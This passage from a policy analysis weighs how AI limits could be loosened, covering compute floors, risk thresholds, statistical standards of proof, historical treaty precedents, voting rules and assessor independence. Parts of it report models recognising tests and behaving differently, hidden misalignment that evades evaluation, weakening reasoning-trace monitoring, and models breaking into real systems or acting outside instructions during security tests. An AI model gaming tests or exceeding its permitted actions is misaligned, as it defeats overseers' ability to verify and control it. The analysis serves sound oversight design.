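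The safety share is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capability. Lifland and colleagues would make companies publish the code and results, so a company that used its safety share to improve its products would pay for the work and give its competitors the benefit. But companies might protect their best methods by keeping them out of safety experiments, which would make the research less relevant to the newest models. To limit the damage, Lifland and colleagues would start with a floor of about 5%, let auditors approve exceptions, and raise the floor to 25% once it was producing enough safety progress. Even then, their modelling assumes that the safety work would help capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, which doubles the effective allowance for capability research.

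A percentage limit also allows the amount of computing power used for capabilities to grow. Suppose a company cuts the share of its computing power that it uses for capabilities from 45% to 5%, but its total computing power triples each year. After two years, it uses as much on capabilities as it did before the cut. An absolute limit would prevent this, but regulators would have to choose between one limit for everybody, which favours small companies, and limits based on past use, which reward the companies that used the most.

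An alternative to these floors is a rule that companies may use a model in their own AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would have the most effect if AI was improving very quickly, so people who doubt that this will happen should have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to decide which uses count as AI research, and if safety work were exempt, companies could label other research as safety work. A developer could also claim that a much-improved model was only an update to an old one. Restarting the nine months after any further training would prevent this, but a company that retrained a model to fix a security flaw would have to wait another nine months before using it for research.

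### One percent a month

The last option is a limit on risk itself. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that each company's work would lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below, for example, 1% a month. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best system if regulators run it well. A company could be allowed to move faster if it used safer methods, whereas the compute floors slow everyone down equally. Most of the extra time from the compute floors also comes while AI is still relatively weak.

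Proponents of relying on assessors' risk estimates acknowledge several weaknesses. Companies would press assessors to find little risk, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. A government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. Assessors concerned with near-term danger might give companies little reason to invest in long-term safety research. A badly run version might also crowd out rules that are harder to game.

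A 1% monthly risk adds up to a much larger risk over a year. If a company runs a 1% risk of catastrophe every month, and the risk in one month does not affect the next, its chance of getting through a year without a catastrophe is 0.99^12, or about 89%, so its risk for the year is about 11%. Three companies at the limit would have a combined chance of 0.99^36, or about 70%, so their combined risk would be about 30%. The true total would be lower if the main danger were a flaw they shared, because the companies would then tend to fail together.

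The 1% monthly threshold comes from an illustration in which a full-speed race carries a 75% risk of AI taking over and careful regulation cuts this to about 40%. Three companies, each running a 1% risk a month, would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. Lifland and colleagues call the threshold "enormously high" and compare it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk, spread evenly over the month, is about 14,000 times that rate.

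A monthly limit also does not limit the total risk. If the same three companies stayed at 1% a month for three years, the combined risk would be about 66%, without any of them breaking the rule. The law could instead set a total for the whole industry, such as 5% over three years, and require work to stop when the companies had used it up. Somebody would have to divide that total between competitors. An even split would allow each of the three companies only about 0.05% a month, and assessors probably could not reliably tell that from 0.5%.

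A drafter who adopts a risk limit should therefore keep a simpler rule in force alongside it, such as the nine-month rule, so that one mistaken or biased estimate cannot remove every restriction. The simpler rule would sometimes hold back safe work, which is the waste Lifland and colleagues hoped to avoid by measuring risk directly.

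## Setting the standard of proof for a safety milestone

If assessors can't reliably tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.5% one, they will also struggle to say when a limit on AI can safely be loosened. Several plans instead tie loosening to a safety milestone, which is met when researchers have achieved a specified safety result and others have checked it. The drafter must then decide how much evidence is enough. Biologists faced this choice in the 1970s, when they restricted genetic engineering and then loosened the restrictions in steps.

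### The recombinant DNA rules

Recombinant DNA techniques move genes from one species into the cells of another. Researchers first reported the method in 1972, and some soon feared they might accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that spread disease. Paul Berg of Stanford University chaired a committee that asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at Asilomar, California, and recommended that most of the work go ahead under containment.

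The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes two kinds of containment. Physical containment had four levels, from P1, equivalent to a hospital's microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists reached through glove ports into airtight cabinets. Biological containment meant using organisms that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. Most experiments used K-12, a harmless strain of *E. coli*. At the stricter levels, researchers had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight, and send NIH data on its survival. The guidelines specified both kinds of containment for each permitted type of experiment and banned others.

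In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserted DNA could not make it cause disease. After two rounds of public comment, NIH revised the guidelines in December 1978, lowering containment levels generally and exempting the least hazardous experiments. The revision also let anyone propose later changes. NIH published each proposal at least thirty days before an open meeting of its advisory committee, which voted on it, and the NIH director made the decision. NIH then changed the guidelines about every three months.

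According to Johnson's *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (1982), about 80% of studies used the K-12 strain. NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for some of them in January 1980 and exempted the strain in July 1981. That year, two scientists proposed making the remaining rules voluntary. The committee considered the idea for ten months, then voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

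Talbot credits NIH's risk-assessment experiments with part of the scientific support for these changes. But NIH did not propose its programme of experiments until April 1979, four months after the first large relaxation, so the experts' agreement about K-12 probably mattered more in 1978.

Several things made the decision easier. Because NIH banned only some experiments, researchers gained experience with the technique that worried them. By 1983, Talbot reports, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. The strain NIH exempted in 1981 was also the one the experts had discussed in 1977, so the evidence was still relevant. NIH could relax the rules for one organism while keeping them for others, which limited the damage a mistake could do.

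Non-specialists could follow the argument too. In 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to P3 and P4 research at Harvard and MIT while a review board studied the question. The board's members, who included a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business, knew nothing about recombinant DNA when they started. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions.

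An AI plan would have fewer of these advantages. A cap on training compute forbids the systems whose safety is in question, unless the plan allows a few contained runs above the cap, much as P4 laboratories allowed the riskiest permitted experiments. Developers replace their models every few months, so evidence about one may not apply to the next. Unlike a bacterium in a P4 cabinet, a model may also behave differently when it is being observed.

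Recombinant DNA research also turned out to be safer than many scientists had feared. NIH's procedure never had to detect a real danger, so we can't tell from its success whether the standard of proof was high enough.

Arms inspectors have an easier task than either group. They count missiles that exist on the day of the inspection, and another team can repeat the count. A safety milestone is a prediction about how a system will behave in situations nobody has tried, and sometimes about systems nobody has built. Missing one missile in a thousand does little harm to a treaty, but missing one dangerous AI system could defeat the purpose of the limit.

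### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a treaty requires that a system fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, and testers run *n* trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%, or (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. For a bound of 1 in 10,000, the testers need about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total.

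Trials are independent if, for a given failure rate, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Thirty thousand rewordings of ten questions would be much weaker evidence than 30,000 different tasks. The trials must also resemble real use, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. Someone who finds the one request in a million that defeats a safeguard will keep using it. For deliberate misuse, the time skilled attackers need to break a system is more informative than its average failure rate.

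A rate of 1 in 10,000 is also too high for a catastrophic failure. A system that handled a billion requests a week would fail 100,000 times a week at that rate. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take three billion clean trials, or about 340,000 years of testing if each trial lasted an hour and ran one at a time. Aircraft makers can't prove by flying that they meet their one-in-a-billion standard, so they argue from tests of separate parts and from backup systems that are unlikely to fail together. Developers would need a similar argument for an AI model, but they can't take a model apart and test its components in the same way.

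### What a passed test is worth

Even a good test can mislead if most of the systems tested are unsafe. Suppose developers submit 1,000 candidate systems, of which 300 are safe and 700 are unsafe. The test passes 80% of the safe systems and 10% of the unsafe ones, so 240 safe systems and 70 unsafe ones pass. Only about 77% of the systems that pass are safe.

A second test with the same error rates helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. It passes 80% of the 240 safe systems, leaving 192, and 10% of the 70 unsafe ones, leaving 7. A system that passes both tests is then about 96% likely to be safe (192 of 199).

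Here independence means that an unsafe system that passed one test is no more likely than other unsafe systems to pass the other. Two tests that both consist of conversations with the model probably aren't independent, since a model that hides a flaw in one conversation can hide it in the next. In the worst case, all 70 unsafe systems pass the second test too, and 192 of the 262 remaining systems (73%) are safe. That share is slightly lower than after a single test, because the second test removed only safe systems.

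Repeated attempts make a pass even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a developer may take a test up to five times and needs to pass only once, and that the results are independent. A safe system fails all five attempts with probability 0.2^5, or 0.03%, so nearly all 300 safe systems pass. An unsafe system fails all five with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, so 41% of unsafe systems, or 287, pass. The chance that a system that passes is safe falls to about 51%.

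A treaty can prevent this by making developers register every attempt before it begins and report every failure. Developers will sometimes have good reasons to repair a system and try again. Testers should then use new questions, because otherwise they can't tell a repaired system from one that has learned the test.

These results also depend on the assumption that 30% of the candidates are safe, and nobody knows the true figure. The table shows how likely a system that passes is to be safe, under three starting assumptions.

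| Share of candidates that are safe | One pass | Two independent passes | One pass in up to five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 77% | 11% |
| 30% | 77% | 96% | 51% |
| 80% | 97% | 99.6% | 91% |

Two governments could therefore see a system pass the same test and draw opposite conclusions. They do not need to settle their original disagreement if they can agree on the tests' error rates. If safe systems pass a test 80% of the time and unsafe ones pass 10% of the time, each independent pass multiplies the odds that a system is safe by eight. Three passes multiply the odds by 512, which would raise a government's estimate from 5% to about 96%. But requiring all three passes would also reject about half of safe systems.

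To estimate how often unsafe systems pass a test, testers must try it on systems they know to be unsafe, so they would have to build some on purpose. They cannot do this for systems more capable than anyone can build or safely contain.

### What the evidence of 2026 can support

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes requiring a government AI project to make an "affirmative" safety case before each new stage. The developer would have to show that continuing is safe, and a lack of evidence would count against continuing. A few AI companies publish roughly this kind of argument, though mostly about models they have already built.

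Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is one of the most detailed of its kind. Its section on misalignment rests on eight claims, one of which is that a severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's general behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence. It judges such a misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models, and again based on its tests of the current ones. Its experiments with adversarially designed training and its review of how it trained the current models each lead it to judge the misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

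Weaker findings can be combined into a stronger one if they would not all be wrong for the same reason, as with the two tests above. Here they might all be wrong together. If models can hide a flaw from testers, both the good record of earlier models and the good test results of current ones are weaker evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Their best guess, like Anthropic's conclusion, was that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently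 ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's reasoning matters for a relaxation trigger. A model may be safe because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, because it would not try to, or because safeguards would stop it. Raising the limit on capability removes the first of these protections, so evidence that supports continued use of today's models may not support building stronger ones. A drafter can therefore require the developer to assume that the model is capable of the harm and show why the harm would not happen.

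A test result also has to indicate how a model will behave outside the test. Researchers found in 2026 that models can often recognise a test and behave differently when they do. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that this may be more common in its own models than it believes. In the earlier example, if unsafe systems recognised the test and passed it as often as safe ones, a pass would leave the chance that a system is safe unchanged at 30%.

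The opposite error can also occur, where a model behaves worse in the real world because it treats it as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

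Developers have also relied on reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. This evidence is getting weaker because newer models solve more hard problems without writing out the steps and can better control what their written reasoning reveals. Testers can measure how reliable it still is by instructing a model to misbehave secretly and counting how often people notice when they read its reasoning. A milestone that depends on written reasoning should require testers to repeat this check for every new model.

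In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues that the field is not ready for verification. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or disprove. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to game them. Cotra wants outside investigators to produce far more evidence and publish enough of it for other scientists to reach their own conclusions. Readers could then also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire friendly ones.

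Companies want to protect their methods, which limits what they will publish, and publication would not settle every dispute. When METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. In late 2026, a safety case is useful for finding the weak step in an argument, but it is not yet strong enough to justify ending a limit by itself.

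### Weighing the candidate milestones

The main candidates for a safety milestone fail in different ways, so they are more useful together than any one is alone.

**Expert consensus.** Finke suggests that signatories could appoint a council to estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, 25 years, with and without the agreement. (Finke's text reverses the comparison, so the agreement would end when it was reducing the risk most.) A council can weigh evidence that nobody knows how to measure. Consensus among its members would show that informed people are persuaded, but they could all be wrong, especially if they all relied on the same company's data. The Falmouth experts were judging one familiar bacterium, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse finds little scientific consensus about how hard AI alignment is, and quotes Anthropic's view that it could be anywhere from "very easy to impossible".

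A milestone should ask the council about the systems that the next phase would allow, because experts could agree that today's models behave well and still oppose building stronger ones. For example, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Council members should record their estimates separately before discussing them.

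Finke describes a research programme by Tegmark and Omohundro that would extract the algorithm a neural network has learned and then prove mathematically that it meets a safety requirement. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, so it would not require billions of trials, and a model could not pass by recognising a test. But it would show only that the system meets the requirement as written, and some requirements, such as "never helps anyone to build a weapon", are much harder to make precise than "never sends data outside this building", which can perhaps be made precise. Finke says many AI developers treat provably safe systems as out of reach. Even if AI systems could find the proofs quickly, people would still have to write the requirement, and rival governments would have to accept it.

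Developers could also choose a system so simple that the proof is easy. Finke would guard against this by requiring proofs for a class of systems that could deliver a significant share of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI. A more modest milestone could require a proof about a model's confinement software, which is smaller and easier to specify than the model itself.

**Interpretability results.** Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model to explain its outputs. Some hope to list all the concepts, or "features", that a model uses. With a complete list, they might find a hidden goal in a model that behaved perfectly under test. This would be valuable because the errors of interpretability methods would be partly independent of those of behavioural tests. However, researchers have no agreed way to tell when a list is complete. Until they do, failing to find a dangerous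 feature is weak evidence that none exists.

The parties to a treaty could test the method. One team would train hidden flaws into some models and leave others alone, and another team would try to identify the flawed ones. If the second team missed one in ten, the parties would estimate the error rate at 10%, the figure used in the earlier calculation. That estimate might be too low, because planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident in training.

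**A record without incidents.** A clean record is attractive because anyone can understand it, but the same rule of 3/*n* limits what it can show. Five years (60 months) without a catastrophe rule out only a monthly risk above about 5%. Lifland and colleagues use a risk of 1% a month as an illustration, and showing that the risk was below that level would take about 25 years without a catastrophe. The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant.

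Smaller incidents are more common, so their absence would be more informative, but only if someone looked thoroughly. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts, and the company didn't find the fourth break-in, which happened in January, until August 2026, when it was gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. A treaty that counted reported incidents would have recorded none in spring 2026, even though at least one had already happened.

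Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse before it discovered the problem. If a clean record brought looser limits, companies would have less reason to search for such failures. A milestone should therefore specify how much the developer must search and let an outside body repeat part of that search.

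Deliberate tests can provide more information than waiting. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside its instructions in nine of 43 runs of a security test by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the safeguards that protect general users, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. But the incident shows that a test can itself cause harm, and tests of stronger models would need better containment than this one had.

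**Successful predictions.** Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that if a method for reducing deception or other misbehaviour keeps working reliably as models get larger, alignment may be easier than feared. A drafter could turn this into a milestone by asking developers to publish, before each larger training run, a prediction of how well a safety method will work on the new model. Outside testers would then check the prediction. Several correct predictions in a row would be better evidence about the next model than good results on the current one.

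The method could still fail at the next size, because capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly with scale. Anthropic's report lists this possibility among the limits of its argument. Each relaxation should therefore be small. If the predictions had held for every tenfold increase in compute up to 10^24 FLOP, the plan could permit a single contained run at 10^25 and keep that size illegal for everyone else until the testers had reported on the run.

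## Deciding who certifies the evidence and who makes the decision

The people who certify the evidence for a trigger should usually not be the ones who decide whether to act on it. Engineers can judge whether a system passed its tests, but they have no authority to accept a risk on behalf of a country. If they did, every government would have reason to pressure them during the assessment. Politicians have that authority, but if they also establish the facts, they can delay an unwelcome decision by disputing the evidence.

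Having one body certify the evidence and another make the decision does not guarantee that a plan will move to its next phase. The parties to the ozone treaty separated these jobs and turned a partial cut into a complete phase-out within five years. The UN Security Council also separated them when it disarmed Iraq, but it kept its embargo for more than a decade after Iraq had destroyed most of its weapons.

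### The Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to protect the ozone layer. Its main targets were five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their consumption of these gases at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. The last cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to stop it.

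Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess the limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each reassessment. The panels cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of its loss, and the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. They report what would probably happen under different limits and which uses have substitutes, but they can't change the limits themselves.

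The parties can do so under Article 2(9) by adopting an adjustment, which changes the size or timing of the cuts for a chemical that the protocol already covers. The secretariat circulates each proposal six months before a meeting, and the parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the proposal. The 1987 text also required that majority to represent at least half of total consumption, which protected the largest users. The parties later replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing and industrial countries. An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, without new ratification.

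An amendment changes the treaty itself, for example by adding a chemical to its list. It binds only the governments that ratify it.

Before the parties met in London in June 1990, the scientific panel had reported that atmospheric chlorine would at least double during the next century even if every country made the 1987 cuts. The parties used an adjustment to turn the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and an amendment to add other chemicals, including carbon tetrachloride. The adjustment took effect in March 1991 and the amendment in August 1992. In November 1992, another adjustment moved the CFC phase-out in industrial countries forward to the start of 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

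The parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, so nobody has seen what a state would do after losing a vote. The possibility of a vote probably still helped, because a government that held out could not expect to block the others forever.

The ozone problem was also easier than AI is likely to be. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and chemical companies expected to sell the substitutes. Scientists could measure the ozone layer directly. The adjustments that created the phase-out all tightened the limits, so they provide little evidence about using a two-thirds vote to loosen one.

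An AI agreement could still copy the distinction between adjustments and amendments. Lowering a compute threshold as algorithms improve resembles an adjustment, and the threshold would always be out of date if every legislature had to ratify each reduction. Adding a new kind of restriction, such as a ban on certain research, resembles an amendment.

### Iraq and Resolution 687

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres and its nuclear weapons programme. A new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), would inspect and destroy the weapons and missiles, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. The Council had embargoed nearly all trade with Iraq since August 1990, and two paragraphs of the resolution set out how the embargo could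 end.

Under paragraph 22, the ban on buying Iraq's exports, above all its oil, would have "no further force or effect" once the Council had approved a compensation programme for war damage and agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament. Under paragraph 21, the Council would review the ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days in light of the Iraqi government's "policies and practices", including its compliance with all the relevant resolutions.

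Paragraph 22 looks like a compelling trigger, because completing a list of actions would end the oil embargo. But the inspectors only reported on Iraq's progress, and the Council had to agree that the list was complete. A Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. Any one of those five could therefore keep the embargo in place, whatever the inspectors found. (The Iran nuclear deal later reversed this veto, so that one permanent member could bring UN sanctions back.)

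American officials soon indicated that they would use this power. In May 1991, Robert Gates, the deputy national security adviser, said that all possible sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein was gone, and President George H. W. Bush took a similar position two weeks later. In March 1997, Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the argument that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons.

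These statements weakened Iraq's reasons to cooperate. Iraq gave up a weapon or a secret with each honest disclosure, and under paragraph 22 it was supposed to regain oil revenue in return. If Washington would block that revenue regardless, Iraq gained little by disclosing more than the inspectors were likely to find. In October 1998, Iraq wanted an assurance that a planned review of its compliance could lead to the end of the oil embargo. The Council refused, and Iraq stopped cooperating. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq that December, and the Council's inspectors did not return for nearly four years.

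But the veto can't explain all of Iraq's behaviour. Iraq had already omitted its biological weapons from its first declaration, in April 1991, before Gates spoke. That summer it secretly destroyed many weapons and kept too little proof, so it later struggled to show they were gone. UNSCOM nevertheless destroyed about 690 tons of chemical agents, which suggests inspections backed by military threats can work even when the promised reward is doubtful.

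After the invasion of 2003, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and had abandoned its biological programme by the mid-1990s. Iraq had therefore met much of the condition years earlier, but this had not been recognised under the procedure. The group also concluded that Saddam wanted to rebuild some of these capabilities after sanctions ended. If that intention justified keeping the embargo, as a defender could argue, then disarmament was the wrong condition to write into paragraph 22.

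A drafter who foresees this kind of conflict can ask each government before it signs whether it would accept relaxation if the condition were met. Any further demands belong in the text. The drafter can also give the certifier's finding some force of its own, for instance by letting it take effect unless a majority of the deciders vote against it.

### One report, two voting rules

Suppose evaluators send the same report on a planned training run to the American and Chinese governments. The Americans estimate a 2% chance that the run will cause a disaster, and the Chinese estimate 10%. Both would reject any run with a risk above 5%. The run doesn't start if both governments must approve it, but it goes ahead if both must agree to stop it. The evidence, the estimates and the tolerance for risk are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the decision rule.

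The same effect appears in larger groups. The table shows how often a system would go ahead under four rules if five panel members judged independently and each approved a safe system 90% of the time and a dangerous one 30% of the time.

| Rule | Safe system goes ahead | Dangerous system goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to proceed | 59% | 0.2% |
| Four of five must agree to proceed | 92% | 3% |
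| Three of five must agree to proceed | 99% | 16% |
| All five must agree to stop | Over 99.9% | 83% |

Requiring four votes instead of five allows many more safe systems, with a fairly small increase in danger. But members who rely on the same company's data will tend to make the same mistakes, which would make the strict rules less protective than they appear in the table. Members may also vote for reasons other than safety, as the United States did over Iraq. A demanding rule protects whichever policy is already in force. The International Whaling Commission, for example, needs three-quarters of the votes to change a catch limit, which protects the current pause on commercial whaling.

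The MIRI agreement mostly requires unanimity to proceed, both in its Executive Council and at the training sites. Any run large enough to need approval must have it in writing from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side may refuse. Once training begins, however, stopping a run can also require unanimity. The technical body may order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities, but Scher and colleagues give each Council member a veto over that body's decisions. As drafted, China or the United States could veto a pause on its own country's run. The drafters could prevent this by exempting pause orders from the veto for a fixed period.

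The Council also appoints the head of the technical body and adopts its budget, both by consensus. Neither government alone could install a friendly director, but either could leave the body without a new director or a new budget. A longer budget cycle, with the money paid in advance, would weaken that threat.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes a different voting rule for much the same limits. Its council has fifteen members, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, and decides most matters by majority. Members seek consensus on threshold changes but vote if they have not reached it after 24 hours. Ten members are a quorum, so six votes could change a threshold even if the United States and China both opposed it. This avoids a deadlock between the two countries, but they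 own most of the world's advanced AI and would be unlikely to join on those terms.

One possible compromise would adapt the Montreal Protocol's separate majorities. Loosening a limit could require two-thirds of the members, including both the United States and China, while tightening one could require two-thirds including at least one of them. Neither power could then loosen the limits over the other's objection or block a tightening alone. Each would have to accept that it might face a tighter limit it had voted against, as the parties to the protocol did.

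### The missing procedure in Plan A

Plan A leaves such questions to bargaining between the United States and China. Under the plan, each country can see the other's AI research, and each can disable the other's AI chips if it accepts losing its own. The July 2026 blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has almost no procedure for settling disputes short of disabling chips.

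The post cites an episode from Plan A's story in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, while American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China agrees to a ban that covers both countries. The critic argues that agreements are supposed to replace such contests of strength with narrower, more predictable ones, and gives the WTO's dispute settlement system as an example. Without a procedure, governments would be reluctant to sign, and nobody could be confident that the deal would produce wise decisions.

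One of Plan A's planners replied in the comments that they had debated how much structure to impose, thought they had chosen well, and would accept a better design if someone proposed one. The planner argued that, in the meantime, open research and a mutual threat to the chips would be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it arose.

The critic answered that the lack of structure would stop leaders from signing the deal. A leader in Beijing or Washington would exchange an uncertain danger from AI for a definite one, because a rival could cripple their country's economy for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Nuclear deterrence has a clear signal, since radar can detect a launch, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project would more likely be a disputed judgement by experts.

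The planner has answered whether Plan A is better than no deal, but not whether governments would sign it. The critic also goes too far in suggesting that any procedure acceptable to one power would tend to be unacceptable to the other. MIRI's consensus rule treats the two powers equally and lets neither be outvoted, although they can deadlock. In the 2031 dispute, the Chinese company would have had to wait while the presidents argued if both had to agree to allow a new training method, but could have carried on if both had to agree to ban it. Plan A could require agreement to allow methods on a short list of risky ones, and agreement to ban any other method. A joint panel could then report on the facts before either government was entitled to threaten the other's chips.

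### Who pays the assessors

Several American proposals would make private organisations the certifiers. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers. LawAI, a legal research group, argues in AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, which would give the certifiers a reason to be lenient.

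The bill forbids a developer from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. This prevents the most direct kind of bribe, but an auditor who reports a serious problem may still lose next year's contract. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where the companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. That model damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers, requires its public governors to outnumber those from the industry, but the public governors' interests can still drift over time.

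LawAI would make developers buy liability insurance, so that insurers would lose money if they misjudged the risk. Insurers might price ordinary accidents well. But an insurer can't lose more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times worse.

Where assessors' pay comes from may matter less than who controls it. From 1999, UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC, employed its inspectors as UN staff and paid them from Iraq's oil revenue. Iraq could not choose the inspectors or cut their pay. Similarly, AI companies could pay a compulsory levy into a fund for assessors, and a public body could assign the assessors to each company for fixed terms.

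Assessors need to be independent of governments as well as of the company. UNSCOM had borrowed many of its staff from governments, and in early 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used its inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. That gave Iraq an argument against letting inspectors back. An international AI plan would need rules on what assessors may take from a company. MIRI's agreement, for example, bars inspectors from removing data from a training site.

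Assessors also need enough access to find problems nobody has told them to look for. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee describes an assessment of several AI companies that relied partly on written questions. METR had to justify each question in advance, company lawyers reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what they had shared. A friend of the employee compared it to checking a building's security by asking whether the owner knew of any unlocked doors. METR's first exercise with an embedded tester involved one employee, who could not tell a manager anything about it for three weeks.

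The employee hopes to see more embedded assessment, but a lone assessor working among a company's staff may come to share their outlook and has no colleague to check judgements with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A plan could require a higher level for each looser phase. The FRONTIER Act would also require verifiers to send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it before the government sees it.

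### The burden of proof

Even good assessors will often find the evidence inconclusive, and the result then depends on who has the burden of proof. In October 2026, a leaked draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress started an argument about who should have it.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. A successful petition would halt the model for an initial 45 days, according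 to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models for 45 days*.

Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft does not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The evaluators would not need a licence, so the department might depend on evidence from the least demanding firm the developer could find.

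The FRONTIER Act also makes the government prove its case, but lets it act first. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on a preliminary determination of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request and show "adequate evidence" for the order. The first order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on a new finding. A court could overturn it only on limited grounds, such as that the decision was arbitrary.

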